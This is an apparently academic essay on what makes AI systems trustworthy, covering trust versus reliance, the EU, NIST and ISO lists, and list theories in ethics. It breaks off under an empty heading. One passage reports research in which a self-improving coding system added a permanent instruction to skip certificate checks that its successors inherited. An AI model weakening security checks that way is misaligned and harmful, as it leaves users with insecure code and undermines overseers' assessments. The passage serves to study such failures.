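# What Makes a System Trustworthy: Explaining the Link Between Its Properties and Its Trustworthiness

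## Trust, reliance and the question of what makes a system trustworthy

An AI system is trustworthy if it deserves the trust that people place in it. Governments, companies and researchers have published lists of the properties such a system should have, among them safety, fairness and explainability (roughly, that people can find out why the system produced a given output). Philosophers who work on trust have asked how these properties relate to trustworthiness. For example, two self-driving cars from different makers might both have every property on the same list. Having those properties may be all that makes the cars trustworthy. Or the properties may only be signs of something else that makes a car trustworthy, which a car could have or lack independently of them. In that case, we would still need to know what that other feature is.

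Simion and Kelp (2023) point out in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that if neither doctors nor patients trust a system's diagnoses, they are unlikely to follow its recommendations, even when the treatment would help the patients. But getting people to trust a bad system would be worse, so we need to know when a system deserves trust as well as what leads people to trust it.

### Reliance and trust

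*Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, a University of St Andrews summary of the philosopher's work, defines relying on a person or thing as acting on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. People rely on buses to keep to the timetable and on chairs to hold their weight. They can also rely on people they don't trust. For example, someone who wants a rumour to spread can rely on a friend who gossips. If the friend keeps quiet this time, the plan fails, but the friend hasn't betrayed anyone.

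Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, list responsibility, commitment and goodwill as the usual candidates. In their example, patients rely on a physician's training to produce correct diagnoses, but they also expect the physician to act in their interest, which a medical degree alone doesn't guarantee. Psychologists tend to use a less demanding definition. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report that the most common definition in psychology is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which doesn't mention the other party's motives.

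Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, retell an example from Hawley that shows what trust involves beyond reliance. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. After enough days, his colleagues have good grounds for relying on him and might stop bringing their own lunch. If John then brings nothing, they will be disappointed, but they will have no reason to feel betrayed, because he had no obligation to feed them.

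Kelp and Simion trace the difference to two types of expectation. A predictive expectation is that John *will* bring sandwiches, and past experience can support it. A normative expectation is that he *ought* to, and only a norm that puts this duty on John can support that. Piling up more experience doesn't turn the prediction into a duty. A thousand days of sandwiches make the forecast safer and leave John as free to stop as he was on the first day. (A long habit can of course grow into a tacit understanding, but then the understanding does the work and not the number of days.)

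The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes an earlier version of Hawley's case, in which a colleague who is a bad judge of quantities always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers. This is only reliance. In a variation, the two enjoy eating together, the colleague describes the plan for tomorrow's lunch, and the other says how much they are looking forward to it. If no lunch appears the next day, feeling betrayed and expecting an apology now seem reasonable, even though lunch may have been exactly as likely in both cases. Hawley thought this was because the conversation had created a commitment, but someone else could accept the contrast and attribute it to an obligation or to the goodwill between the two. I think most readers will agree that the case shows that trusting someone takes more than accurately predicting what they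 will do.

People can also hold a normative expectation without the matching predictive one. The University of St Andrews summary mentions a politician who has made a commitment to act democratically but has a history of corruption. Voters may hold the politician to that commitment without expecting it to be kept. Hawley counted this as distrust, which on her account means believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Not relying on someone isn't enough by itself. Few people rely on their friends to buy them champagne five days a week, but it would be odd to conclude that they distrust their friends. By the same reasoning, a car is no less trustworthy because it cannot cross a river, provided nobody had a right to expect that it could.

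Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can betray anyone, which matters most for accounts that explain trustworthiness by motives. Ordinary speakers seem less troubled by the idea of trusting a machine. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but unnatural to say "I trust the moon". They also describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements about equally in response to advice from either. So people's reliance on a system is a poor guide to whether they trust it, and neither their reliance nor their trust shows whether the system deserves trust.

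### How trust and trustworthiness come apart

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they trust. Ideally the two match, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they often don't. Durán and Pozzi give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Alemi's patients very likely trusted an untrustworthy person because they lacked information. The opposite mismatch occurs when people refuse to believe an honest speaker out of prejudice about the speaker's race or gender.

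In those cases somebody lacks information or judges unfairly, but people can also withhold trust from a trustworthy person without doing anything wrong. Kelp and Simion imagine an impeccably trustworthy person whom a prankster surrounds with misleading evidence that this person is as untrustworthy as anyone could be. Given that evidence, nobody ought to trust the victim, who is still trustworthy. Kelp and Simion compare this to a claim that is true even though nobody has any justification for believing it.

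The opposite case is a well-executed con, which Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023) mention in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*. The victim has every reason to trust someone who doesn't deserve it. Simion and Kelp remark in their earlier paper that rational trust requires trustworthiness. Taken strictly, that would make the victim of a perfect con irrational. The remark works better as a description of the ideal, which is how Simion and Willard-Kyle treat the match between trust and trustworthiness.

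Trust can also fall short when the outcome is good. Suppose George agrees to look after a dog, and the dog comes to no harm, but only because George's parents went to great lengths to make sure of it. Simion and Willard-Kyle say that the owner's trust in George was not fully successful, though George did what the owner asked. Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, goes further and considers a trustworthy borrower who repays a loan, but on this occasion only because of a third party's threat. Carter thinks trust still falls short here, because the lender wanted repayment *through* the borrower's trustworthiness. Similarly, if operators quietly corrected a system's errors before any user saw them, its record would look excellent, but users could not tell from it how much of the credit belonged to the system.

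### Trustworthy for a task and trustworthy overall

A person or system can also be *trustworthy for a task*, meaning worthy of trust to do one particular thing, or *trustworthy overall*, meaning worthy of trust without reference to a particular task. A neighbour may deserve trust to water the plants but not to look after a child. Carter notes that philosophers have tended to study trust in relation to a task and trustworthiness without reference to one, which makes it easy for those studying trust and those studying trustworthiness to talk past each other.

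Someone can be trustworthy for a particular task without being trustworthy overall. A surgeon can be extremely trustworthy in the operating theatre and in no other respect. Simion and Willard-Kyle imagine a professional thief who could not be more trustworthy at fulfilling contracts for stolen goods, and who is untrustworthy overall for that very reason. Whether it is a moral compliment to call someone trustworthy for a task therefore depends on the task.

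Trustworthiness also comes in degrees. In another of their examples, Ann and George both generally wash the dishes when they ought to, and both may fail to during the Eurovision final. George may also fail to when he is about to finish a book, but Ann won't, so she is the more trustworthy dishwasher. Whether either is trustworthy enough depends on the setting, since a restaurant owner can reasonably ask for more than the parent of two teenagers. Calling a self-driving car trustworthy without qualification therefore leaves open what one would trust it to do and how high the standard is. One of the two cars might meet a high standard on a dry motorway but fail a low one in snow.

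### Three senses of "because"

Someone who says that a system's trustworthiness has to do with its explainability could mean that explainability causes people to trust the system, that it is evidence that the system is trustworthy, or that it is part of what the system's trustworthiness consists in. These claims need different kinds of support.

Whether a property causes trust is a question for psychologists. Everett and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether interpretability, the degree to which people can follow a system's inner workings, raises trust. They also note that irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead people's judgements of one another. Even a large and consistent effect on trust would be evidence only about the people who trust the system, not about whether the system is trustworthy. A soothing voice, for example, might make passengers trust a car more without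 improving its brakes.

A property can be evidence that a system is trustworthy without being part of what makes it trustworthy. A medical degree is good evidence that a doctor is trustworthy, because people who hold one have usually learned medicine. But a fraud can forge the certificate, and a good doctor whose certificate burns in a house fire is still a good doctor. A doctor who lost their skill, however, would no longer be trustworthy to treat anyone, even with a degree. Skill seems to be part of what the doctor's trustworthiness consists in. Simion and Kelp use the term "trustworthy-making" for a property in virtue of which a system is trustworthy, as opposed to one that only indicates that it is.

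What makes a system trustworthy is easy to confuse with the evidence that it is trustworthy, partly because common definitions combine them. Durán and Pozzi adopt a definition of trustworthiness as what makes a trustee "demonstrably worthy of trust". Someone can be worthy of trust without being able to demonstrate it, so "demonstrably" must refer to the evidence. A single property can also play several roles. When a carmaker publishes its full crash record, its openness may reassure buyers, and the figures may be evidence that the car is safe. Some people would add that such openness is part of being trustworthy. The question of what makes a system trustworthy is about this last, constitutive role, so surveys of public trust cannot answer it.

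### Sorting cases and explaining them

Even a perfect test for trustworthiness could leave open what makes a system trustworthy. Suppose a vending machine checks coins by weight and diameter, and always accepts genuine coins and rejects fakes. Its rule is *extensionally adequate*, meaning that it sorts every case correctly. But it is not *explanatorily adequate*, because it leaves out what makes a coin genuine. A coin is genuine because the mint issued it, and the right weight and diameter are only features that genuine coins happen to share.

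This distinction hardly matters to the machine's owner until the coins change. If the mint issues a lighter coin, the machine will reject it even though it is genuine, and someone who knew the rule but had never heard of the mint could not tell that the rule was at fault. Simion and Kelp apply the same distinction to accounts of trustworthy AI and use it to argue that the published lists need a rationale.

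Philosophers disagree about what makes someone or something trustworthy, and their proposals fall into four broad kinds. On a *motive account*, which Annette Baier's work of the 1980s made prominent, trustworthiness is reliability that comes from the right motive or character, such as goodwill towards the person who trusts. On a *commitment account*, Hawley's view, being trustworthy means avoiding commitments that one does not fulfil. On a *function account*, which Simion and Kelp defend, an AI system's trustworthiness is its disposition to meet the obligations that its functions give it. On an *institutional account*, a version of which Fei Song has proposed in reply to Simion and Kelp, trustworthiness belongs to the AI system together with the people and organisation that run it.

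## The European Union's list of seven requirements

One of the most influential lists of what makes AI trustworthy comes from the European Union. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, and in April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is an account of this work by the group's coordinator. Many governments and organisations had already produced ethical principles for AI, and the Commission wanted a single framework that companies across the European market could use. The group also wanted to do more than state principles, because a company could sign up to voluntary principles for the publicity and change nothing.

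According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and a system should meet seven requirements to count as trustworthy. The table lists them next to the closest items from the list in the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| EU requirement | What it asks for | Closest NIST characteristics |
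|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and can oversee the system | None of its own |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attack, has a fallback plan, and is accurate, reliable and reproducible | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | The developer protects privacy and controls the quality of data and access to it | Privacy-enhanced |
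| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with an AI system, can trace its decisions and get explanations suited to them | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system is sustainable and benefits everyone, including future generations | None of its own |
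| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress | Accountable and transparent |

### From rights to requirements

Smuha describes how the expert group worked from the abstract to the concrete. The group started from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law, and drew four ethical principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, openness about what a system does and why). It then derived the seven requirements from these principles and wrote questions about each requirement for developers to answer.

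The Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex and ethnic origin. The fairness principle applies this prohibition to AI, such as a system that ranks job applicants, and the fifth requirement makes it more specific by requiring developers to avoid unfair bias. The assessment list includes the question of whether the developer has a procedure for avoiding bias in the data and in the algorithm's design. Organisations tried out a first version of the list between June and December 2019, and the group published the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in July 2020. Developers and deployers answer its questions about their own systems.

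The EU's list therefore has a rationale. It covers bias, for example, because people have a right not to suffer discrimination, and a system that marks down women's applications violates that right. This rationale explains why the requirements are ethical requirements, but not yet why a system that meets them deserves trust.

The gap is easiest to see with environmental well-being. Suppose two hospitals run identical copies of a program that reads X-rays, one in a data centre powered by coal and the other in one powered by wind. The coal-powered copy does worse on the sixth requirement, and there may be good ethical reasons to object to it. But a radiologist has as much reason to trust its readings as those of the wind-powered copy. A defender of the list could answer that the coal-powered copy is less trustworthy overall, because the public trusts developers not to damage the environment.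 That may be right, but it is an additional claim about trust, which someone could reject while accepting every right in the Charter.

Braun and Albrecht, in *The Necessity and Possibility of Trustworthy AI*, raise a similar worry. They call the EU's assessment list "eclectic" and ask why an ethics guideline's aim should involve trust at all. They answer that relying on an AI system carries the same kind of risk as relying on another person, and that nobody can remove this risk entirely without losing what makes the system worth using. People usually manage such risks by trusting partners who deserve it. This is a good reason to want trustworthy AI, but it doesn't show whether the EU chose the right seven properties.

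The expert group did connect some items to trust. For instance, it wrote in the guidelines that explicability is crucial for building and maintaining users' trust. But this is a claim about what causes people to trust a system, and people can trust something that isn't trustworthy, as they do when a con artist charms them.

### The list in the AI Act

The seven requirements have an indirect place in EU law through the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which imposes binding rules that depend on how risky a system is. In Recital 27, one of the explanatory statements that precede the rules, lawmakers describe the seven as "non-binding ethical principles" that help to make AI "trustworthy and ethically sound". According to Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff, should take the 2019 guidelines into account.

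Several of those binding rules correspond to items on the list, including data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but environmental well-being has no counterpart among the requirements for high-risk systems. For systems outside the high-risk category, *Article 95 Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the EU's AI Office and the member states to promote voluntary codes that apply some or all of the high-risk requirements. Lawmakers suggest in *Recital 165*, also reproduced by the firm, that this may lead to wider use of "ethical and trustworthy AI".

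The Act's stated purpose, which Donati (2024) quotes in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, includes promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but the Act's article of definitions has no entry for "trustworthy". Mantelero (2025) criticises the legislators for building the Act mainly around risk management instead of key principles written for AI. That choice leaves the link between a system's properties and its trustworthiness unexplained. A company can meet its legal duties under the Act without showing that its system is worthy of trust.

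### Lists from NIST and ISO

NIST's seven characteristics overlap heavily with the EU's seven requirements, but the differences matter if such lists are supposed to record what trustworthiness is. NIST has no separate item for human oversight or the environment, and it divides safety, security and accuracy among three items where the EU has one. It is hard to say which list is right on these points without some idea of what the items have in common.

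NIST does give its list some structure by treating validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics. This makes sense, since a fair and well-documented system is of little use if it doesn't work. NIST also acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict and that they rarely all apply in every setting. But this structure doesn't explain why a characteristic such as accountability makes a system more worthy of trust.

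The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) comes closer to offering an explanation. Its 2022 technical specification 5723 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It then lists examples of characteristics, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and notes that different ones apply in different contexts. The definition explains why privacy belongs on the list for a medical records system, since patients expect it, and why the list should change from one system to another. Fairness isn't among ISO's examples, but under this definition it would count wherever stakeholders expect it.

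The difficulty is that these expectations could be predictive or normative. If ISO means predictive ones, a system could become more trustworthy because its users had given up on it. For example, travellers who have learned that a railway's chatbot gives the wrong platform half the time will predict exactly that, and the chatbot will verifiably meet their prediction. So the definition works better if it refers to what stakeholders may *legitimately* expect. But then we need to know which expectations are legitimate, and ISO's definition doesn't tell us. (A fraudster is presumably a stakeholder in a program that writes scam emails, and expects it to deceive people.)

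The requirement of verifiability raises a separate problem. Under ISO's definition, a system that meets every legitimate expectation would not be trustworthy if nobody could check that it does. One might instead say that the system is trustworthy but nobody is in a position to know it, as with the victim of the prankster in Kelp and Simion's example. ISO may have included the evidence for trustworthiness in its definition because a standards body has reason to care about what an assessor can check.

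### What researchers mean by trustworthiness

Researchers on AI ethics haven't settled on an answer either. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from two major conferences, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 (without AIES 2025, which had not yet appeared) for papers that used the word "trustworthiness" in the main text, and found 241, 83 from AIES and 158 from FAccT. They removed six extended abstracts, screened the other 235 and kept the 43 that contributed to understanding the trustworthiness of an algorithmic system. They excluded papers that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it.

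Three of the researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers to check whether their classifications matched. Their agreement was moderate at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion and recoding.

Of the dimensions the team took from ISO's standard, transparency came up most often, in 21 of the 43 papers. Accountability and explainability each appeared in 12, and safety and reliability in only three each. These counts probably reflect the conferences as much as trustworthiness itself, since FAccT has transparency and accountability in its name and many safety researchers publish elsewhere. Still, a list built from these papers would be rather different from NIST's, which has reliability as its base.

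Mehrotra and colleagues sorted the papers' ideas of trustworthiness into seven themes, and found what they call a fundamental tension between two of them. Some researchers think trustworthiness depends mainly on transparency, meaning that people can see how a system works, while others think it depends on demonstrated reliability, whether or not anyone can see how the system works. A town might have to choose between two programs that predict floods. One uses a simple formula that any engineer can check, and it missed three of the last twenty floods. The other is a neural network that nobody fully understands, and it missed one. Researchers who emphasise transparency have a reason to favour the formula, and those who emphasise reliability have a reason to favour the network, so a list that includes both properties doesn't settle which program the town should choose.

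Mehrotra and colleagues also found no explicit method for verifying or validating trustworthiness in 34 of the 43 papers they reviewed. Researchers often conflated measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness, for example by asking how much users trust a system and treating the answer as a fact about the system. In a section that asks whether AI trustworthiness is "just a checklist", Mehrotra and colleagues warn that a focus on compliance can create a false sense of security. An organisation might meet every procedural requirement without addressing people's reasons for distrusting it.

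Mehrotra and colleagues recommend that developers explain why they chose particular attributes of trustworthiness and how they combined them into an overall score. They think there is no ground truth about, for example, how much trustworthiness a given explainability score amounts to. So philosophers aren't the only ones who ask for a rationale, since anyone who wants to put a number on trustworthiness needs a way to decide what to count and how heavily to weight it.

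### What a correct list would still leave out

Simion and Kelp make the philosophical case against list accounts, which name the properties of trustworthy systems without saying why those properties belong on the list. Even if a list sorted every AI system correctly, we could still ask why it did, as we could with the vending machine's rule for coins. They ask, for example, why a list should include explainability but not transparency, and what would justify adding transparency if we decided that it belonged.

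They also warn that a list without a rationale may cover only paradigmatic systems, the familiar kind that its writers had in mind. People who apply it to an unusual system could then rely on something untrustworthy, or refuse to trust something trustworthy. A list that sorted every case correctly, including the unusual ones, would avoid this problem, but nobody has a list that they know does this. The EU's expert group could only test its questions on the systems of 2019, so people who use them on later systems are extrapolating. An explanation would help them judge when that is safe.

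Purves, Sturm and Madock make the same demand in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, an extended abstract from 2024. They accept that fairness, accountability and transparency are valuable, but object that nobody who proposes them as criteria has explained why a system that satisfies them is worthy of trust. They want an analysis that identifies the fundamental features that make a system trustworthy, which people could then use to evaluate the criteria on a list. Their own analysis looks at a system within the institution that uses it. They also raise the possibility that meeting the criteria makes the *organisation* worthy of trust, which matters for the EU's list because it includes things like redress that only an organisation can provide.

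Simion and Kelp's other objection is that a list may describe systems that are merely reliable rather than trustworthy. Donati quotes Katherine Hawley's example of the difference, in which you could demand an apology from a friend who carelessly broke your vase, but not from a shelf that collapsed under it. Simion and Kelp doubt that the properties on the usual lists are enough to make a system more than reliable.

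This objection can be applied to the EU's list because even fairness and privacy, which seem to go well beyond reliability, can be redescribed as reliability in a particular respect. A vending machine that gives every customer the same chocolate for the same coin is reliably non-discriminatory, but nobody would conclude that it is more than a reliable machine. A system that meets more of the requirements is reliable in more ways, and it isn't obvious that being reliable in any number of ways makes it trustworthy.

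The derivation from fundamental rights gives the expert group a better reply. If applicants have a right not to suffer discrimination, they are entitled to expect fair treatment, and an applicant who doesn't get it has been wronged as well as disappointed. This is the kind of normative expectation that separated trust from reliance in the lunch examples. But the duties that correspond to these rights fall on governments, employers and other people or organisations. The rights may therefore explain why an employer who uses a fair system is trustworthy, without showing that the system is.

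### List theories in ethics

Simion and Kelp say that both problems affect all list-based theories. Philosophers have long argued over list theories in ethics, so ethics is a good place to check whether people who propose a list need to explain why its items belong on it.

Some philosophers think that several different things make a person's life go well, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), Roger Crisp separates the question of which things are good for people from the question of why they are good for them. He calls theories that answer the first question enumerative and theories that answer the second explanatory. Two people could agree that only pleasure is good for people, while one thinks it is good because of how it feels and the other because it fulfils human nature. Christopher Woodard argued in 2013 that philosophers should classify theories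 of well-being separately on each question, because the traditional classification mixes the two.

Crisp's distinction suggests a more charitable reading of the EU's list. The expert group offered an enumerative theory to developers who needed to know what to check, so it would be unfair to criticize it as a bad explanatory theory. Simion and Kelp's objection has force against the stronger claim that trustworthiness consists in having these seven properties.

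Even that person may not owe an explanation. Guy Fletcher defends a list theory of well-being with six items: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Critics of such theories complain that the items look arbitrary. Fletcher replies, in part, that the same kind of question arises for theories with only one item. Someone who thinks that pleasure alone is good for us can also be asked why, and will eventually have to say that it just is. If that answer is acceptable for one item, it seems acceptable for six.

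A similar argument concerns moral duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed duties to keep promises, make amends, show gratitude, distribute goods justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Critics thought this was just a heap of unrelated duties. Ross replied that it was better to be faithful to the facts than to reach simplicity too quickly, and he welcomed any deeper basis for the list that people might find on further reflection. David McNaughton later defended Ross in "An Unconnected Heap of Duties?", arguing partly that a list can be systematic without resting on a single principle. For example, Ross derived the duty to obey the law from gratitude, an implicit promise and the good that laws do. The EU's expert group similarly derived its seven requirements from four principles.

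### How good are the replies?

These debates provide three replies to Simion and Kelp: every explanation leaves something unexplained, a unified account isn't necessarily true, and a checklist can be useful without a theory behind it.

Explanations have to stop somewhere, and "pleasure is good" is a plausible place to stop because it is hard to name anything further that pleasure is good *for*. "Explainability makes a system trustworthy" is much less plausible, because people readily give reasons for wanting explanations, for instance that they need one to contest a decision. The importance of explainability also seems to depend on the system. A job applicant rejected by a ranking program has a strong claim to an explanation, while hardly anyone wants one from a spam filter that has just caught an obvious scam. A property that matters in some places and barely at all in others usually matters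 because of something else. The defender of a list can say that each item always counts for something and that only its weight changes, as Ross thought about duties. But then we would want to know what determines the weights.

The point about unity seems right, and it should make us cautious about philosophers' alternatives to lists. ISO's definition is about as unified as a definition can be, and it still has trouble with the railway chatbot. A list that leads to correct judgments is better than a single principle that doesn't. Trustworthiness may also consist of several different things, with no single principle behind them. The best explanation would then describe each of them and how they fit together, which is more than a list account provides but less than Simion and Kelp hope for.

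Lists are also useful in practice because people can often agree on a list when they would never agree on a theory. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in which people with violently opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights so long as nobody asked them why. The EU's expert group faced similar disagreement. Smuha reports that its 52 members, and the more than 500 people who commented on the first draft, held irreconcilable views on some topics, such as whether to discuss artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most things that people can). If the group had needed to agree on a philosophical account of trustworthiness first, it would probably have published nothing.

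But someone usually needs to understand what a checklist is for, even if its users don't. Pilots can go through a pre-flight checklist without knowing much aerodynamics, but when the manufacturer changes the wing, an engineer has to decide which checks still make sense, and needs more than the old checklist to do so. So it seems reasonable for developers to use ALTAI without a theory of trustworthiness, but less reasonable for anyone to revise it without one.

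### When items conflict or a new kind of system appears

The expert group knew that its requirements could conflict. Its example was predictive policing, which may reduce crime but may also involve surveillance that restricts people's liberty. The group treated all seven requirements as equally important and included handling trade-offs under accountability. Organisations should therefore reason about conflicts and document their decisions, but the guidelines give them little help in resolving the conflicts.

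A rationale can help resolve conflicts between requirements by identifying what each one is for. Suppose a hospital wants to keep detailed records of every case its diagnostic system handles so that auditors can examine them, but patients want the hospital to delete their data. Accountability then conflicts with privacy. If the point of the audit is to find out whether the system makes systematic mistakes, the hospital may be able to remove the patients' names and keep the rest, since auditors rarely need names to find a pattern of errors. The hospital can see this only because it knows what the records are for. A rationale won't always produce a solution like this, since even someone with a single value can face hard choices, as when the same medicine could save either of two patients.

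AI systems that improve themselves are a good test of whether existing lists of requirements suit new kinds of system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that can change their own models, instructions and tools, as well as the procedure for making such changes. To decide what trustworthiness would require of these systems, the team merged the EU's list, NIST's list and several others into eight groups of requirements. Most of the groups are familiar, such as fairness and privacy. One includes corrigibility, which the EU's list doesn't mention by name. A corrigible system cooperates when authorised people correct it or shut it down.

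Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why a one-off check is not enough for such systems. Roesner and Kohno gave a self-improving coding system tasks that involved self-signed security certificates, which normally trigger a warning because no outside authority vouches for them. The part of the system that makes improvements responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean data. The original version might have passed an assessor's checklist, but that result would have been little evidence of how its successors would behave.

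The lists cover this case fairly well, since they already included security, which is where the new system failed. But they didn't indicate how long a system has to stay secure or how to assess the procedure that produces new versions. Pu and colleagues add these questions at three levels: the single update, the later versions that inherit it, and changes to the improvement procedure itself. They start from the idea that trustworthiness concerns whether reliance on a system is justified for its intended use. This one-line rationale explains why the extra questions matter, because people will be relying on the later versions, but it doesn't explain what trust would add to reliance.

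### Four tests for an explanation

The arguments so far suggest four tests for any explanation of what makes an AI system trustworthy. No author discussed above proposes them as a set, and people with different views of trust will weigh them differently.

An explanation of trustworthiness should show which items belong on the list and why. This test comes from Simion and Kelp, who ask why one property belongs and another doesn't, and from Purves and colleagues, who make a similar demand. An explanation can leave out items that the EU's expert group chose, but it should give a reason for each omission. It could imply, for instance, that environmental well-being is an important ethical requirement but has nothing to do with the trustworthiness of an X-ray program. If it left out almost everything, we would have to wonder whether it was about the same subject.

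An explanation should also account for why different systems need different items on the list. Simion and Kelp say that their account, which appeals to a system's functions, can explain why a program that scores people's creditworthiness needs to be explainable while many of the workings of a diagnostic system don't. NIST and ISO also accept that different characteristics matter in different settings, so the point isn't specific to one philosophical theory. An explanation fails this test if it treats every item as equally necessary everywhere, or if it allows for variation but doesn't let us predict where it will occur.

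The requirement that an explanation separate trustworthiness from reliability comes from the philosophical literature on trust, and from Simion and Kelp's complaint that lists omit the distinction. Purves and colleagues add that an account shouldn't separate the two by reserving trustworthiness for full moral agents, which would rule out trustworthy AI from the start. The separation requirement is the most controversial of the tests. Donati reports that most philosophers who write about AI think machines can be reliable but never trustworthy. These philosophers would see failing the test as the correct result for machines, and would think an account that passes is probably wrong.

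Finally, an explanation should not be circular. This is an ordinary standard for explanations, and the one that the improved version of ISO's definition has trouble meeting. Suppose we say that a system is trustworthy if it meets people's legitimate expectations. If we then define legitimate expectations as the ones a trustworthy system would meet, we have explained neither term. To avoid this, we have to specify what people may expect of a system, or what the system ought to do, without relying on a prior idea of which systems are trustworthy.

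## Kant's daily walk and accounts based on motives

According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant took his afternoon walk so punctually that people in Königsberg set their clocks by it. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) uses Kant's regularity to distinguish trust from reliance. In Baier's version, Kant sleeps in one day. The neighbours who use his habits as a clock may be disappointed, but he hasn't let them down, let alone betrayed them.

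Kant's neighbours had plenty of evidence that he would walk on time, but his punctuality had nothing to do with them. He would have kept the same hours if the street had been empty. Suppose instead that a neighbour had to take medicine at half past three, and that Kant knew this and made a point of passing the window at that time. If Kant then stayed at home one day without warning, the neighbour could reasonably feel let down, even if Kant was no more punctual than in the first case.

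On a motive account, trustworthiness is reliability that comes from the right source, and Kant's punctuality comes from the wrong one, habit. (A commitment account could explain the case by saying that Kant had tacitly promised to pass the window.) Philosophers who accept a motive account disagree about what the right source is.

### Goodwill and discretion

Baier thought the right motive was goodwill towards the person who trusts, so fear isn't enough. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, people may still have to buy food there, and may count on a new security guard to frighten off poisoners. They then rely on other shoppers' fear without trusting those shoppers. One relationship can also involve both reliance and trust, as when customers rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit and also trust the shopkeeper to want them to stay healthy.

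Baier described trust as letting someone take care of a thing you value, with some discretion about how to do it. Even a child who takes a letter to the postbox has some discretion. If the police have sealed the box, the child has to decide whether to bring the letter home or look for another box. Discretion has limits, though. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if the intention is kind.

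Discretion helps explain why motives matter. You hardly need to know someone's motives if you can tell them exactly what to do and check that they did it. But if you leave decisions to them, they can act against your interests and pass the result off as an honest mistake. Baier imagines an old-fashioned husband who leaves the children's upbringing to his wife, and who concludes that she does as he wants only because she fears punishment. He has stopped trusting her, and if he is sensible he will leave her almost no discretion, since she could use it to undermine him.

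Baier thought there was something morally rotten about such a relationship. By her test, trust is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. For example, gullibility weakens when a person learns that someone is counting on it, while professional pride usually does not.

The usual objection to Baier's account is that trustworthiness does not require goodwill. People trust strangers for directions without supposing that the strangers care about them, and George can be a trustworthy dishwasher without any noble feelings about the work. Nancy Potter also objected that goodwill is not enough, because a convicted felon can have a relationship of real goodwill with his mother and still not be someone we would call trustworthy.

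### Self-interest and character

Russell Hardin thought that self-interest could explain what Baier explained by goodwill. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that I trust you because I think you value our continuing relationship, which gives you an interest of your own in taking my interests into account. He called this encapsulated interest. It explains why a plumber who hopes for more work from you may be more trustworthy than one who is about to retire abroad, even if neither likes you.

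The obvious difficulty is that the relationship may stop being worth keeping. One of Hardin's own examples comes from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an army officer lends army funds to a merchant, Trifonov, and both profit. Trifonov repays each loan only because doing so gets him another. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the last loan and denies that there was ever an arrangement.

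Potter's case of the sexist employer supports a similar point. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the employer treats female employees well only because he expects legal sanctions if he doesn't. His employees can rely on him while the law stays in force, but calling him trustworthy seems wrong. Potter concluded that trustworthiness is a virtue. On Potter's account, a trustworthy person can be counted on, because of their character, to take care of what others entrust to them, and responds to trust in a way that suits the relationship and fits with other virtues, such as justice and compassion.

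This explains what the employer lacks, but the definition comes close to saying that trustworthy people are people one can trust. The encyclopedia also points out that the employer is the sort of person who cares about avoiding sanctions, so his employees can count on him because of the sort of person he is. Potter needs to say which sorts of character qualify without using trustworthiness to pick them out.

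### Responding to people who count on you

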